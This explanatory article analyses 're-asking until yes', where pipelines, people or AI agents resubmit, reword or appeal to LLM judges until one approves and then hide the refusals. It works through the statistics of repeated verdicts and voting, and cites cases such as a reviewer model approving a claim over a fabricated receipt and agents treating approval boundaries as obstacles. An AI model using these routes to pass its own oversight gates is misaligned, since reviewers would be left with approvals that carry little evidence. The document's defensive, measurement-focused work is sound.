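# Re-asking until you get yes: how repeated queries undermine AI oversight

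## What re-asking until yes is

Re-asking until yes means asking for a judgment repeatedly, stopping at the first favourable answer, and acting on that answer as if it were the only one. It can happen wherever someone needs approval and can ask for it more than once. People did this long before computers, but companies now use language models to approve code changes, refunds, insurance claims and the actions of other AI systems, and a language model can give a different answer when asked the same question again.

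Suppose a software team's pipeline sends each AI-written code change to a language model for review before merging it into the main codebase. The model returns no for one change, and the pipeline submits the same code again. The model returns no a second time, then yes on the third try, so the pipeline merges the change and logs it as "approved". The log entry doesn't show the two rejections, so an engineer who reads it later can't tell this change from one that passed on the first try.

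Most of the vocabulary comes from this case. The review step is a *gate*, a check that must return yes before an output, an action or a model may proceed. Each yes or no is a *verdict*, and human reviewers and ordinary tests can also give verdicts. The reviewing model is an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) that grades or approves an output or action. The *asker* is the person, team or program that wants the approval and decides whether to ask again. Here the asker is the pipeline, though it could also reasonably be whoever wrote the pipeline's retry rule.

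Gates of this kind are in daily use. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes its own in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Up to seven specialised models examine a change, and a coordinating model turns their findings into a decision. A critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not, because the company chose to lean towards approval. In 30 days the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes.

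Two numbers describe how well a gate works on a single ask. The *false-acceptance rate*, f, is the chance that it returns yes to something that should fail. The *true-acceptance rate*, t, is the chance that it returns yes to something that should pass. A perfect gate would have f = 0 and t = 1, but real gates make both kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the automatic checkers used in AI training, cites an LLM verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems (f about 0.34, t about 0.84). Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of bad answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones (f = 0.02, t = 0.61). The chance of at least one wrong yes rises as the number of asks grows.

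The sequence no, no, yes does not prove that the code is faulty. A gate with t = 0.61 rejects good work about two times in five, and an asker who believes in the work will suspect the gate, sometimes correctly. But someone equally confident in a faulty change would leave the same log.

### What can change between one ask and the next

Each submission in the example was a *fresh draw*, a new verdict on identical input with no memory of the earlier ones, and the danger is that a yes comes by chance alone. Setting the judge's temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero does not always remove that chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tried this with Google's gemini-2.5-pro, which compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times, and the ten verdicts were not unanimous on 10 of the pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found inconsistent verdicts, with a mean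 flip rate (how often repeated verdicts disagree) of 13.6%, and above 20% for 28% of questions. These judges were picking the better of two answers, so the figures do not carry over directly to an approve-or-reject gate. If a judge is truly deterministic, repeated queries about the same plan produce no new observations, as *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) points out, so the asker has to change something to get a different verdict.

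One thing the asker can change is the pressure, by staying in the conversation and insisting, pleading or complaining. The judge may then say yes because of the insistence rather than the item itself. How well this works depends on the judge. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM reviewers 130 requests, such as insurance claims, that the written criteria clearly ruled out. After a denial, polite persistence and emotional appeals won approval at most 1.9% of the time in any model setting they tried. Those reviewers had explicit criteria and a sheet of verified facts, which many judges lack.

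The asker can also reword the question or take it to a different judge. Among enough prompts and models, one will probably be lenient about this particular item. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of attacks on AI personal assistants, shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. Two judge models assessed the same scenarios involving GPT-5.6 Sol. If a harmful verdict from either judge was enough, 50.0% of the scenarios counted as harmful, but if both had to agree, 19.6% did. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined researchers' use of LLMs to label text and concluded that deliberately choosing the model and prompt can make almost any result look statistically significant, even when the choice is limited to top-performing models.

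Finally, the thing judged can change. Editing code and resubmitting it is how review is supposed to work, but it is also where a judge's blind spots matter most, because the verdict looks the same whether an edit improves the work or only its chances with that judge. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) treats the general case, in which a generator proposes candidates, a verifier scores them, and the search ends when one looks acceptable. A generator that adapts to past scores can find candidates that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, so a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances when it is queried repeatedly. Producing many outputs at once and keeping the best-scoring one (*best-of-n*) carries the same risk without any editing.

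Real cases mix these kinds of re-asking. Suppose an engineer rewrites the description of a change, fixes one of its two bugs and reruns the review. The engineer has altered both the wording and the change itself, and the judge's answer can also vary randomly between runs. If the answer is now yes, it is hard to know which of the three caused it.

### Telling the failure from legitimate repetition

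A lot of repeated asking is harmless, and some of it is good practice. It becomes a failure when the asker asks again only because the answer was no, and the earlier refusals cannot affect the final decision. Both are true of the pipeline in the example.

Averaging a fixed number of verdicts differs from re-asking until yes because the stopping point doesn't depend on the answers and every verdict counts. The repetition measures the judge's noise instead of exploiting it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether AI agents that had left files unread admitted it, omitted it or claimed otherwise. To find out how far a single verdict could be trusted, the researchers collected eight on each of 774 runs and counted them all. A single verdict matched the majority of its eight 97.7% of the time.

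Fixing the number of queries in advance is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) had a model check each chain of reasoning three times and reported how many chains passed every check, most checks, and at least one. Requiring every check to pass reduces false acceptances, while accepting on a single pass reduces false rejections. Accepting on a single pass is an *any-yes rule*, and with three verdicts it accepts exactly the same items as a loop that stops at the first yes and gives up after three tries. The paper's use of this rule is honest because it reports the stricter counts as well. Deciding whether to continue as the results come in may also be sound if every refusal counts, and statisticians have built tests for this purpose.

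Asking again after a real fix is legitimate because the new verdict concerns a different object. Changes at Cloudflare go through 2.7 reviews on average, the initial one plus re-reviews as engineers push fixes. The coordinating model receives its own previous comments on each re-review and must raise any unfixed finding again, so a refusal stays in force until somebody deals with it. (There is a soft spot: a developer who replies "won't fix" also closes the finding.)

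*Our AI Code Review Workflow, 7 Months Later* describes how Atomic Object, a software company, came to a similar arrangement after some frustration. Two runs of its blocking review on the same change could give different findings, and a must-fix problem on one run could go unmentioned on the next. The post attributes most of this inconsistency to each run starting without the context of earlier ones. The team now includes earlier reviews and the code author's replies in each new run, and to overrule the gate, a developer must attach a label and a written justification. Consistency is still a problem, and most changes currently end in an override. Unlike a rerun that happens to pass, an override leaves a visible record of the disagreement.

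Retrying after a timeout or a server overload discards no verdict, because none was returned. A retry handler should not treat "no" as another error. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a reviewer that approves or denies risky actions by the company's coding agent, Codex, and the system handles timeouts and denials differently. After a timeout, Codex receives a note that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. After a denial, it receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround.

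Appeals with new evidence are the hard case because they depend on whether the evidence is real. In one experiment by Yao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly denied a claim for a broken stand mixer and twelve plates because the file held no proof of ownership. The customer replied that a receipt was attached. There was no receipt, but the model approved the claim. The same model denied it when the researchers put the identical message in a fresh copy of the request. Across seven model settings, a made-up fact sent after a denial led to approval for between 14% and 95% of the requests. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none. So an appeal passes the test only if somebody checks the new evidence before the judge sees it, and the researchers recommend verifying such claims and adding them to the fact sheet first.

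### Who asks, and why it needs no bad intent

The two marks don't depend on motive. A team may rerun the review until it clears because it badly wants to ship, or a programmer tired of flaky failures may write a loop that resubmits on anything other than yes. The gate has the same weakness in both cases, but the second may be harder to notice because nobody decided to ignore a refusal. An AI agent can also keep re-asking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, observe that optimising an agent to complete its user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. OpenAI therefore halts the agent's run after repeated denials.

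Human overseers were the first to re-ask until they got a yes. A release manager does this when they rerun a safety check on an unchanged product until it passes. *A History of the OOS Problem* (BioPharm International, 2007) describes how drug manufacturers did the same with failed laboratory tests, a practice called "testing into compliance".

Red-teamers attack a system to find its faults, so the yes they want is a successful attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison of two methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and its rival 0.31. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the rival got a single response. The number of tries was fixed in advance rather than ending at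 the first yes, but the score still leaves out the failed ones.

A red-teamer may leave out failed attempts when showing that a model can produce a harmful output, but not when reporting how often it does. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a reproducible harmful output as strong evidence that the model can produce it, and no number of failed attempts would undo that. A success rate, however, depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as on the model.

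Re-asking is most mechanical in automated pipelines. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a command in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, that takes a condition such as "all tests pass". After each turn of work, a small, fast model judges whether the condition holds. A verdict of "not yet met" starts another turn, and the loop is designed to stop when the verdict is "met". In the loop's favor, the work can change between checks, the reason for each refusal guides the next turn, and the transcript shows every verdict. However, the evaluating model doesn't run commands and can judge only what is already in the conversation. A limit on turns is optional, but Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises setting one, such as "stop after 5 tries".

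A loop of this kind can pass faulty work even when no one is gaming it. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) ran one on 36 faulty AI-generated video clips, with a judge model checking each clip and up to four rounds of repair. By the end the judge had passed every clip, but only 28% were actually fixed. The model that planned the repairs was not gaming the judge, since it chose to generate the clip again in all 13 of its decisions. Because it made only 13 decisions across 36 clips, most clips must have passed the first check, so the judge's high false-acceptance rate accounted for more of the wrongly passed clips than repetition did. The judge had been reading the system's execution log along with the video. When the researchers restricted what the judge received, the share of clips that were actually fixed rose to 86%.

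## How repeated asking weakens a yes

Take a gate with a false-acceptance rate f of 5%, and a code change with a security hole in it. On one ask the change has a 5% chance of getting through. For several asks it is easier to work out the chance that every answer is no. One ask returns no with probability 1 − f. If the asks are independent (among bad items, an earlier verdict is no guide to a later one), n asks all return no with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one yes is therefore

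1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 5%, the chance that a bad change gets at least one yes is 5% for one ask, 22.6% for five, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. So a pipeline that stops only after ten refusals passes about two in five bad changes, even though the gate's error rate on each ask hasn't changed.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) uses the same algebra to get correct answers from a model. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, all N independent runs fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so with enough runs at least one answer is almost certain to be correct. When someone keeps asking a gate about bad work, the repetition instead makes it likely that the gate will approve the work by mistake at least once.

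### What a yes is worth when the refusals are hidden

An engineer who finds "approved" in the log can judge how far to trust it by the usual measure, the likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing this record if the item is good divided by the chance of seeing it if the item is bad. Multiplying the odds that the item is good before the review by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose the gate approves 90% of good changes (its true-acceptance rate, t) and 5% of bad ones. On a single ask, a good change is then 18 times as likely to get a yes as a bad one. If half of all submitted changes are good, about 95% of those approved are good.

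Now let the pipeline ask up to ten times and log only the yes. A good change is almost certain to get one, since it fails only if a 10% event happens ten times in a row. A bad change gets one 40.1% of the time. The log entry now favours "good" by only about 2.5 to 1, and 29% of the approved changes are bad, up from 5%. In general the ratio is

[1 − (1 − t)^n] / [1 − (1 − f)^n]

and it tends to 1 as n grows, because both good and bad items eventually get their yes. At twenty asks it is 1.6. A stricter gate starts from a better place but slides in the same way: with f = 1%, a single yes is worth 90 to 1 and a yes somewhere in ten is worth about 10 to 1.

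### What it is worth when they are on record

Suppose instead that the log shows all ten verdicts, nine refusals and then a yes. Each refusal is 9.5 times as likely for a bad change as for a good one (0.95 against 0.10). Together, the nine refusals give odds of about 630 million to 1 against the change, and the yes reduces those odds by a factor of 18, to about 35 million to 1. That number is absurdly large, for a reason explained below, but the evidence does point against the change. The asker has the same yes in both cases, and the only difference is whether the reader can see the refusals before it.

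Shorter records are less clear-cut. For this gate, the sequence no, no, yes from the opening example counts against the change by 5 to 1. For a gate like AceMath-7B-RM (f = 0.02, t = 0.61), the same three verdicts would favour the item by about 5 to 1, because its refusals are much weaker evidence than this gate's and its acceptances are stronger. A reader needs to know both error rates to tell whether such a record favours the item or counts against it.

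The number of asks is very informative because good changes tend to pass after fewer asks than bad ones. Nine in ten good changes pass on the first ask, compared with only one in eight of the bad changes that pass within ten asks. A log that omits refusals therefore loses most of the information that could distinguish the two groups.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that the value of a report depends on how the speaker chose what to report. A later essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, calculates the effect for a coin that favours either heads or tails, landing on the favoured side two times in three. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they would have reported those three flips whatever the result, the chance that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If they report all the heads and only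 the heads, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is 0.06.

Refusals hidden by re-asking are harder to reconstruct than the missing tails in the coin example. The number of flips is known, so anyone who knows the reporting rule can work out how many tails were left out. A reader who knows that a pipeline retries up to ten times can correct the strength of a yes from 18 to 1 down to 2.5 to 1, but can't tell how many refusals this particular change received. A reader who doesn't know about the retries will take the yes at 18 to 1.

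A known limit on the number of asks offers a way out, at least in theory. In the model that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse, a sender runs one public test and may then run further tests in private, showing only the results that help. The receiver isn't sure how many private tests the sender could have run. If the receiver did know the limit, the sender could prove that nothing was missing by running that many and disclosing them all. For a gate, a hard cap of ten calls and a log with ten entries would do the same job. The uncertainty can hurt the sender too, since a wary receiver discounts good news that may have been filtered. (Their receivers are fully rational. A busy engineer skimming a merge log probably discounts nothing.)

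### Some bad items pass more easily than others

So far, every bad item has had the same 5% chance of being accepted on each ask. With real judges, that chance usually varies by item. A judge may catch a hard-coded password every time but miss a subtle race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of two processes, almost every time. The chance that a given judge accepts a particular item is called the item's *acceptance propensity*, and the 5% is only an average over bad items.

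Medicine offers a clean example because doctors repeat tests and later learn who was ill. Diagnostic researchers call the any-yes rule the "OR" rule, or "believe the positive". *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a stool test for colorectal cancer that 1,299 people without the disease took twice. The first test wrongly flagged 9.9% of them. If the two tests were independent, 18.9% should have had at least one false alarm, but only 13.6% did, because the errors tended to recur in the same people. The second test wrongly flagged 49% of those the first had wrongly flagged and 4% of the rest, so the false alarms were due partly to something about the person and not just to chance on the day.

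*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) builds this into the formula by drawing each item's propensity from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), which equals f for bad items. When both parameters are below 1, the curve is highest near 0 and 1, so most items are either nearly certain to fail or nearly certain to pass.

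An item with propensity q gets n refusals with probability (1 − q)^n. Averaging that over the beta distribution gives the chance that a randomly chosen bad item is refused n times running:

β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+n−1)/(α+β+n−1)

The chance of at least one yes is one minus this product. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, write the product more compactly as B(α, β+n)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. They derive it for repeated attempts at a problem, but the algebra is the same for repeated verdicts on an item. They also show that the correlation between two tries on the same item is 1/(α + β + 1).

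With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the mean is still 5% and the correlation is 0.5, close to the 0.48 that Fanshawe and colleagues found in people without cancer. The chance that a bad item is refused every time is now the product 0.95/1 × 1.95/2 × 2.95/3 and so on. A bad item's chance of a yes is 5% on the first ask. If it keeps being refused, that chance falls to 2.5% on the second ask, 1.7% on the third, and 0.5% on the tenth, because items that the judge tends to miss get through early and those still being resubmitted are mostly ones it reliably catches. Over ten asks, 13.8% of bad items pass instead of 40.1%.

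The table compares the two models. The evidence columns show how strongly a yes favours "good" when the log omits the refusals. In the last column, good items also vary, with a mean of 90% and the same correlation.

| Asks allowed | Bad items passed, independent asks | Evidence for "good" | Bad items passed, varying propensity | Evidence for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 18 to 1 | 5.0% | 18 to 1 |
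| 5 | 22.6% | 4.4 to 1 | 11.0% | 8.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 2.5 to 1 | 13.8% | 7.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1.6 to 1 | 16.6% | 6.0 to 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.0 to 1 | 23.0% | 4.3 to 1 |

The gap between the models doesn't depend on the beta distribution. Bay and Yearick prove that 1 − (1 − f)^n is an upper bound whenever propensities vary around the same average and there is more than one ask. In the extreme case, where 5% of bad items always pass and 95% never do, a hundred asks pass exactly as many as one. The beta distribution gives the shape of the slow climb between that extreme and the upper bound. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of never succeeding shrinks roughly as n^(−α), which is very slow when α = 0.05. After a thousand asks, about 31% of the bad items would have passed.

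*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measures the same shortfall when a model solves problems rather than judges them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### What the asker loses, the auditor loses too

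When the judge's chance of saying yes varies from item to item, persistence gains the asker much less, but the bad items that do pass are often ones the judge would pass again. In the worked example, a bad item that has just received a yes has a 52.5% chance of another on the next ask, up from 5% if asks were independent. About one bad item in 170 passes all ten times, compared with one in ten trillion under independence.

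An auditor who reruns the gate on such an item keeps getting a yes and has no reason to suspect the item. A majority vote helps only in part, because nearly 4% of the bad items have a propensity above one half and would win however many verdicts were counted. A different judge might not catch them either. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, and at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of them.

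Disclosed refusals are also weaker evidence than they seemed, because nine refusals from one judge are not nine independent opinions. A judge that can repeatedly make the same mistake about a bad item can do so about a good one, and in the worked example 1.3% of good items get no yes in ten asks. Nine refusals followed by a yes now count against the item by about 3.3 to 1, compared with 35 million to 1 if the answers were independent. Hiding the refusals still matters, because it turns 3.3 to 1 against the item into 7.2 to 1 in favour.

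The evidence so far suggests that a real judge's repeated verdicts are highly correlated. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models, which judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the data, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. At those correlations, ten verdicts carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The worked example is at the low end of that range; at a correlation of 0.9, ten asks would pass only 6.4% of bad items. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, but a larger judge in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* was also consistent, with all eight verdicts agreeing on 91% of runs. However, *Pinned and Still Unstable* found a roughly 40-fold range in how often judges change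 their verdicts, so one judge's correlation is a poor guide to another's.

Rautenberg and Schippkus found that their independence formulas matched experiment, but they used a synthetic judge that took the correct label and randomly flipped it 25% of the time, independently on each call. The result confirms the algebra but leaves open whether a real judge behaves this way.

### What has to be measured

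A published false-acceptance rate is enough to fill in only the first row of the table. To fill in the other rows, a team needs repeated verdicts on items it already knows are bad.

The most direct method uses no statistical model. If the pipeline allows ten asks, the team runs each known-bad item through the gate ten times and counts how many items get at least one yes. If ten runs per item are too many, the team can estimate the result from two. The share of bad items that pass both times should equal f² + ρf(1 − f), where f is the share that pass a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. The team can solve for ρ and then set the parameters of a beta distribution to α = f(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − f)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

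Separating the judge's error rates from the correlation between its verdicts is harder without labels. Zhang and Martinez prove that it generally takes five verdicts per item, and that four can leave two different answers that fit equally well. It also requires assuming that the judge accepts good items more often than bad ones. When they left out the correlation and fitted a model with independent verdicts, its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings they tried.

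When estimating how often a checker accepts bad items, the number of distinct bad items tested matters more than the number of verdicts. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a strict symbolic checker with no false acceptances in 400 examples. By the "rule of three" (three divided by the sample size), the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% with 95% confidence. A gate with that rate would pass about 7% of bad items at least once in ten independent asks. Only bad items count towards the limit, so for a test set of 400 that is half good, it would be 1.5%. Repeated verdicts on the same items add less information than verdicts on new ones. If verdicts on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, ten verdicts on each of 40 bad items are worth about 73 independent verdicts, not 400.

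Extrapolating is also risky, because ten verdicts can't distinguish an item that will never pass from one that passes once in a thousand asks. That difference determines whether an asker with no retry limit eventually gets a yes. One of Iyengar's tests forecast how many software problems a growing pool of AI agents would solve. A beta distribution did worse than a more flexible curve because it put too little weight on problems that no agent could solve.

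The bad items also have to resemble the ones the gate will screen. Iyengar found that a fixed set of coding tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A team that upgrades its coding model and keeps its old gate therefore needs bad examples written by the new model before it can trust any of these figures.

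## Asking an LLM judge the same question again

The simplest way to get a different verdict is to resubmit the same item unchanged. This can work because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A judge that is more likely to answer no will therefore sometimes answer yes. If the judge writes its reasons before the verdict, one different word early on can also change its conclusion.

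### Why the verdict changes when the input does not

Temperature sets how strongly the software favours more likely tokens. In the simple model used in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a judge choosing between yes and no returns yes at temperature T with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a/T)), where a is the log-odds of yes at temperature 1. A judge that returns yes 30% of the time at temperature 1 does so 1.4% of the time at 0.2 and never at zero. One that starts at 60% rises to 88% at 0.2 and 100% at zero. A low temperature makes the judge repeat its more likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

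The same researchers had Qwen3.6-27B compare 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the instructions. At temperature 1, two identical calls gave different verdicts about 35% of the time. Lowering the temperature to zero cut this to 0.6%, but the researchers' measure of how much the verdict depended on the wording rose nearly fivefold. Someone who can no longer gain much by resubmitting the same prompt may therefore gain more by rewording it.

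Some variation can remain at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the most probable token, because the probabilities shift slightly between runs. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order in which the chips add the numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token.

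*The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this account to He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may be placed in a different batch each time. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few parts of the network, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts process a token (*DiFR*, 2025).

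Whoever runs the server can remove this variation, but doing so reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. With a fully repeatable judge, there is nothing to gain from resubmitting the same item, but a faulty item that passes once will pass every time.

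### How often verdicts change

Two studies measured flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from an item's majority verdict. The mean was 13.6% in *The Coin Flip Judge?* and about 2.3% in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

The first study, designed as a stress test, used 29 questions, each with two good answers that the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The judges were two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which compared the answers to each question 50 times at temperature 1 and picked the better one each time. The study also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, and the order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions. Some of the changes in verdict therefore came from the reordering, and a pipeline that resubmitted identical input would probably produce fewer.

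The overclaiming study used a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on a better-defined task, since the judge had a list of the files each agent had and hadn't opened. The judge assessed each of the 774 runs eight times from byte-identical input, and its verdicts were unanimous on 91% of the runs. On 43 of the other 69, the verdicts split over whether the report had merely left out the unread files or had claimed to cover everything, which can be hard to tell when a report is vaguely worded.

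The two studies differ in item difficulty, judge strength, task and temperature, so the effects of each can't be separated. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides some separate evidence on difficulty. It repeated verdicts from 16 judges at temperature zero and found that their average agreement with themselves fell from 0.943 on a standard benchmark of chatbot answers to 0.911 on a harder one, where 1 is perfect agreement. Temperature seems to matter more for some judges than others. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* set it to zero, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

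The evidence is mixed on whether stronger judges are more consistent. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found that larger and newer models gave more consistent scores. But the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested was Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest, with a self-agreement of 0.992. It favoured one position in the prompt about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions. Its agreement with the correct labels on the harder benchmark was the third lowest of 21 judges. A team that tests only for repeatability could easily choose a judge like this.

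### Why the unstable items matter more than the average

A judge's average flip rate mixes many items on which it never wavers with a few on which it is close to tossing a coin. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the 14 steadiest questions had a mean flip rate of 2.9% and the other 15 had 23.6%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* shows the same concentration on a much larger set. In its full experiment, gemini-2.5-pro judged 5,000 comparisons ten times each at temperature zero, and its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of them. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. (This measure runs higher than the majority-based flip rate: an item that splits seven to three has a flip rate of 30%, but two of its runs disagree 47% of the time.)

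An asker gains most on items like these. Suppose two gates each review 1,000 faulty changes, and both have a false-acceptance rate of 2%. The first always accepts the same 20 changes and always rejects the rest, so re-asking gains nothing. The second always rejects 900 and accepts each of the other 100 one time in five. If the asker submits each change once, about 20 of those 100 are accepted, but if the asker tries up to ten times, about 89 are. The asker can simply resubmit every rejected change, without knowing which 100 might be accepted.

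The gain from re-asking depends on the item's acceptance propensity, q, which is the chance that a single ask returns yes. With ten asks allowed, the chance of at least one yes rises from q to 1 − (1 − q)^10. The increase is largest when q is about 23%, where the chance of passing rises to 92%. Items with q near zero or near 100% gain little. When gemini-2.5-pro gave inconsistent answers on a comparison, the split was seven to three or closer about half the time. If a gate were that inconsistent on a faulty change and returned yes three times in ten, ten asks would pass the change 97% of the time.

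More stable judges give inconsistent answers on fewer items, but on those items they are about as unstable as other judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the share of comparisons on which repeated runs disagreed at all ranged from about 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On those comparisons, two runs of the same judge disagreed between 34% and 40% of the time for all four judges. A more stable judge therefore gives the asker fewer items to exploit, but those items are almost as easy to exploit.

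Benchmark totals can hide this. The ten reruns of gemini-2.5-pro never changed which of the ten candidate models beat the baseline, because errors on individual comparisons largely cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. When a judge is used as a gate, each decision covers a single item, so errors cannot cancel out. A loop that stops at the first yes also keeps only the errors that favor the asker.

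### Lenient judges

A judge can be consistent and still approve nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that AI models had written about students' faulty Python programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback as invalid.

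In the terms used for gates, that is a true-acceptance rate above 0.96 and a false-acceptance rate above 0.75. At those values, a good item is only 1.28 times as likely as a bad one to get a yes on the first try. Re-asking such a judge makes little difference, since three in four bad items already pass the first time. Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

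These judges date from 2025 or earlier and the study covers one task, so the figures may not hold for newer models or other tasks. Leniency also varies between judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any model, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

A team that knows how lenient its judge is can correct the judge's totals. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models' feedback to estimate their judges' error rates. They could then estimate the share of valid feedback from a model to within 1.2 percentage points. But the correction doesn't identify which of a gate's approvals were wrong.

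### Taking a majority vote

The usual remedy for an inconsistent judge is to ask a fixed, odd number of times and accept the majority verdict. This removes much of the randomness, but it also makes the judge's more frequent answer more likely to be the verdict. Voting therefore works well on faulty items that the judge usually rejects. If the judge accepts such an item 30% of the time, asking up to nine times and stopping at the first yes passes it 96% of the time, while a nine-vote majority passes it only 10% of the time. But if the judge accepts a faulty item 70% of the time, a nine-vote majority passes it 90% of the time.

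The vote also has to be final. If the pipeline reruns the whole vote after each no, up to ten times, it is still re-asking until yes, and the item with a 30% propensity passes 65% of the time.

Voting matters most on questions where the judge's answers are unstable, and those questions also need the most votes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 11 votes were enough on average to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time. On the 15 less stable questions, it took 15 votes to match it 90% of the time, and even 50 votes didn't reliably reach 95%. A vote that matches the majority only gives the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong.

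Iyengar gives an exact condition for when voting does harm. Let F₁ and T₁ be the chances that a single call accepts a wrong answer and a correct one, and let F_k and T_k be the same chances for a majority of k calls. For a given mix of right and wrong answers, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) depends only on the ratio of F to T. So k votes lower precision when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

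Voting lowers precision only when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. T/F is the likelihood ratio of a yes, so this happens exactly when a majority yes is weaker evidence than a single yes.

Iyengar tested this on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had written to two sets of questions, using recorded verdicts from eight LLM judges. Each call went to one of the eight at random, so the experiment tested a mixed panel. Nine calls to a single judge would probably help less, since it would likely repeat its errors.

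On MATH-500, nine calls did not help. They raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so a yes became slightly weaker evidence. Correct answers had been about 1.84 times as likely to be accepted as wrong ones, and this fell to about 1.79 times. This happened because of the overlap in errors noted earlier. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and on those a majority vote usually confirmed the mistake. The practical harm was negligible, as the share of problems for which the system chose a correct answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

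On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting helped. Taking a vote over nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Fewer wrong answers there were accepted by most of the judges. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points when the system had 4 candidate answers to choose from, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64.

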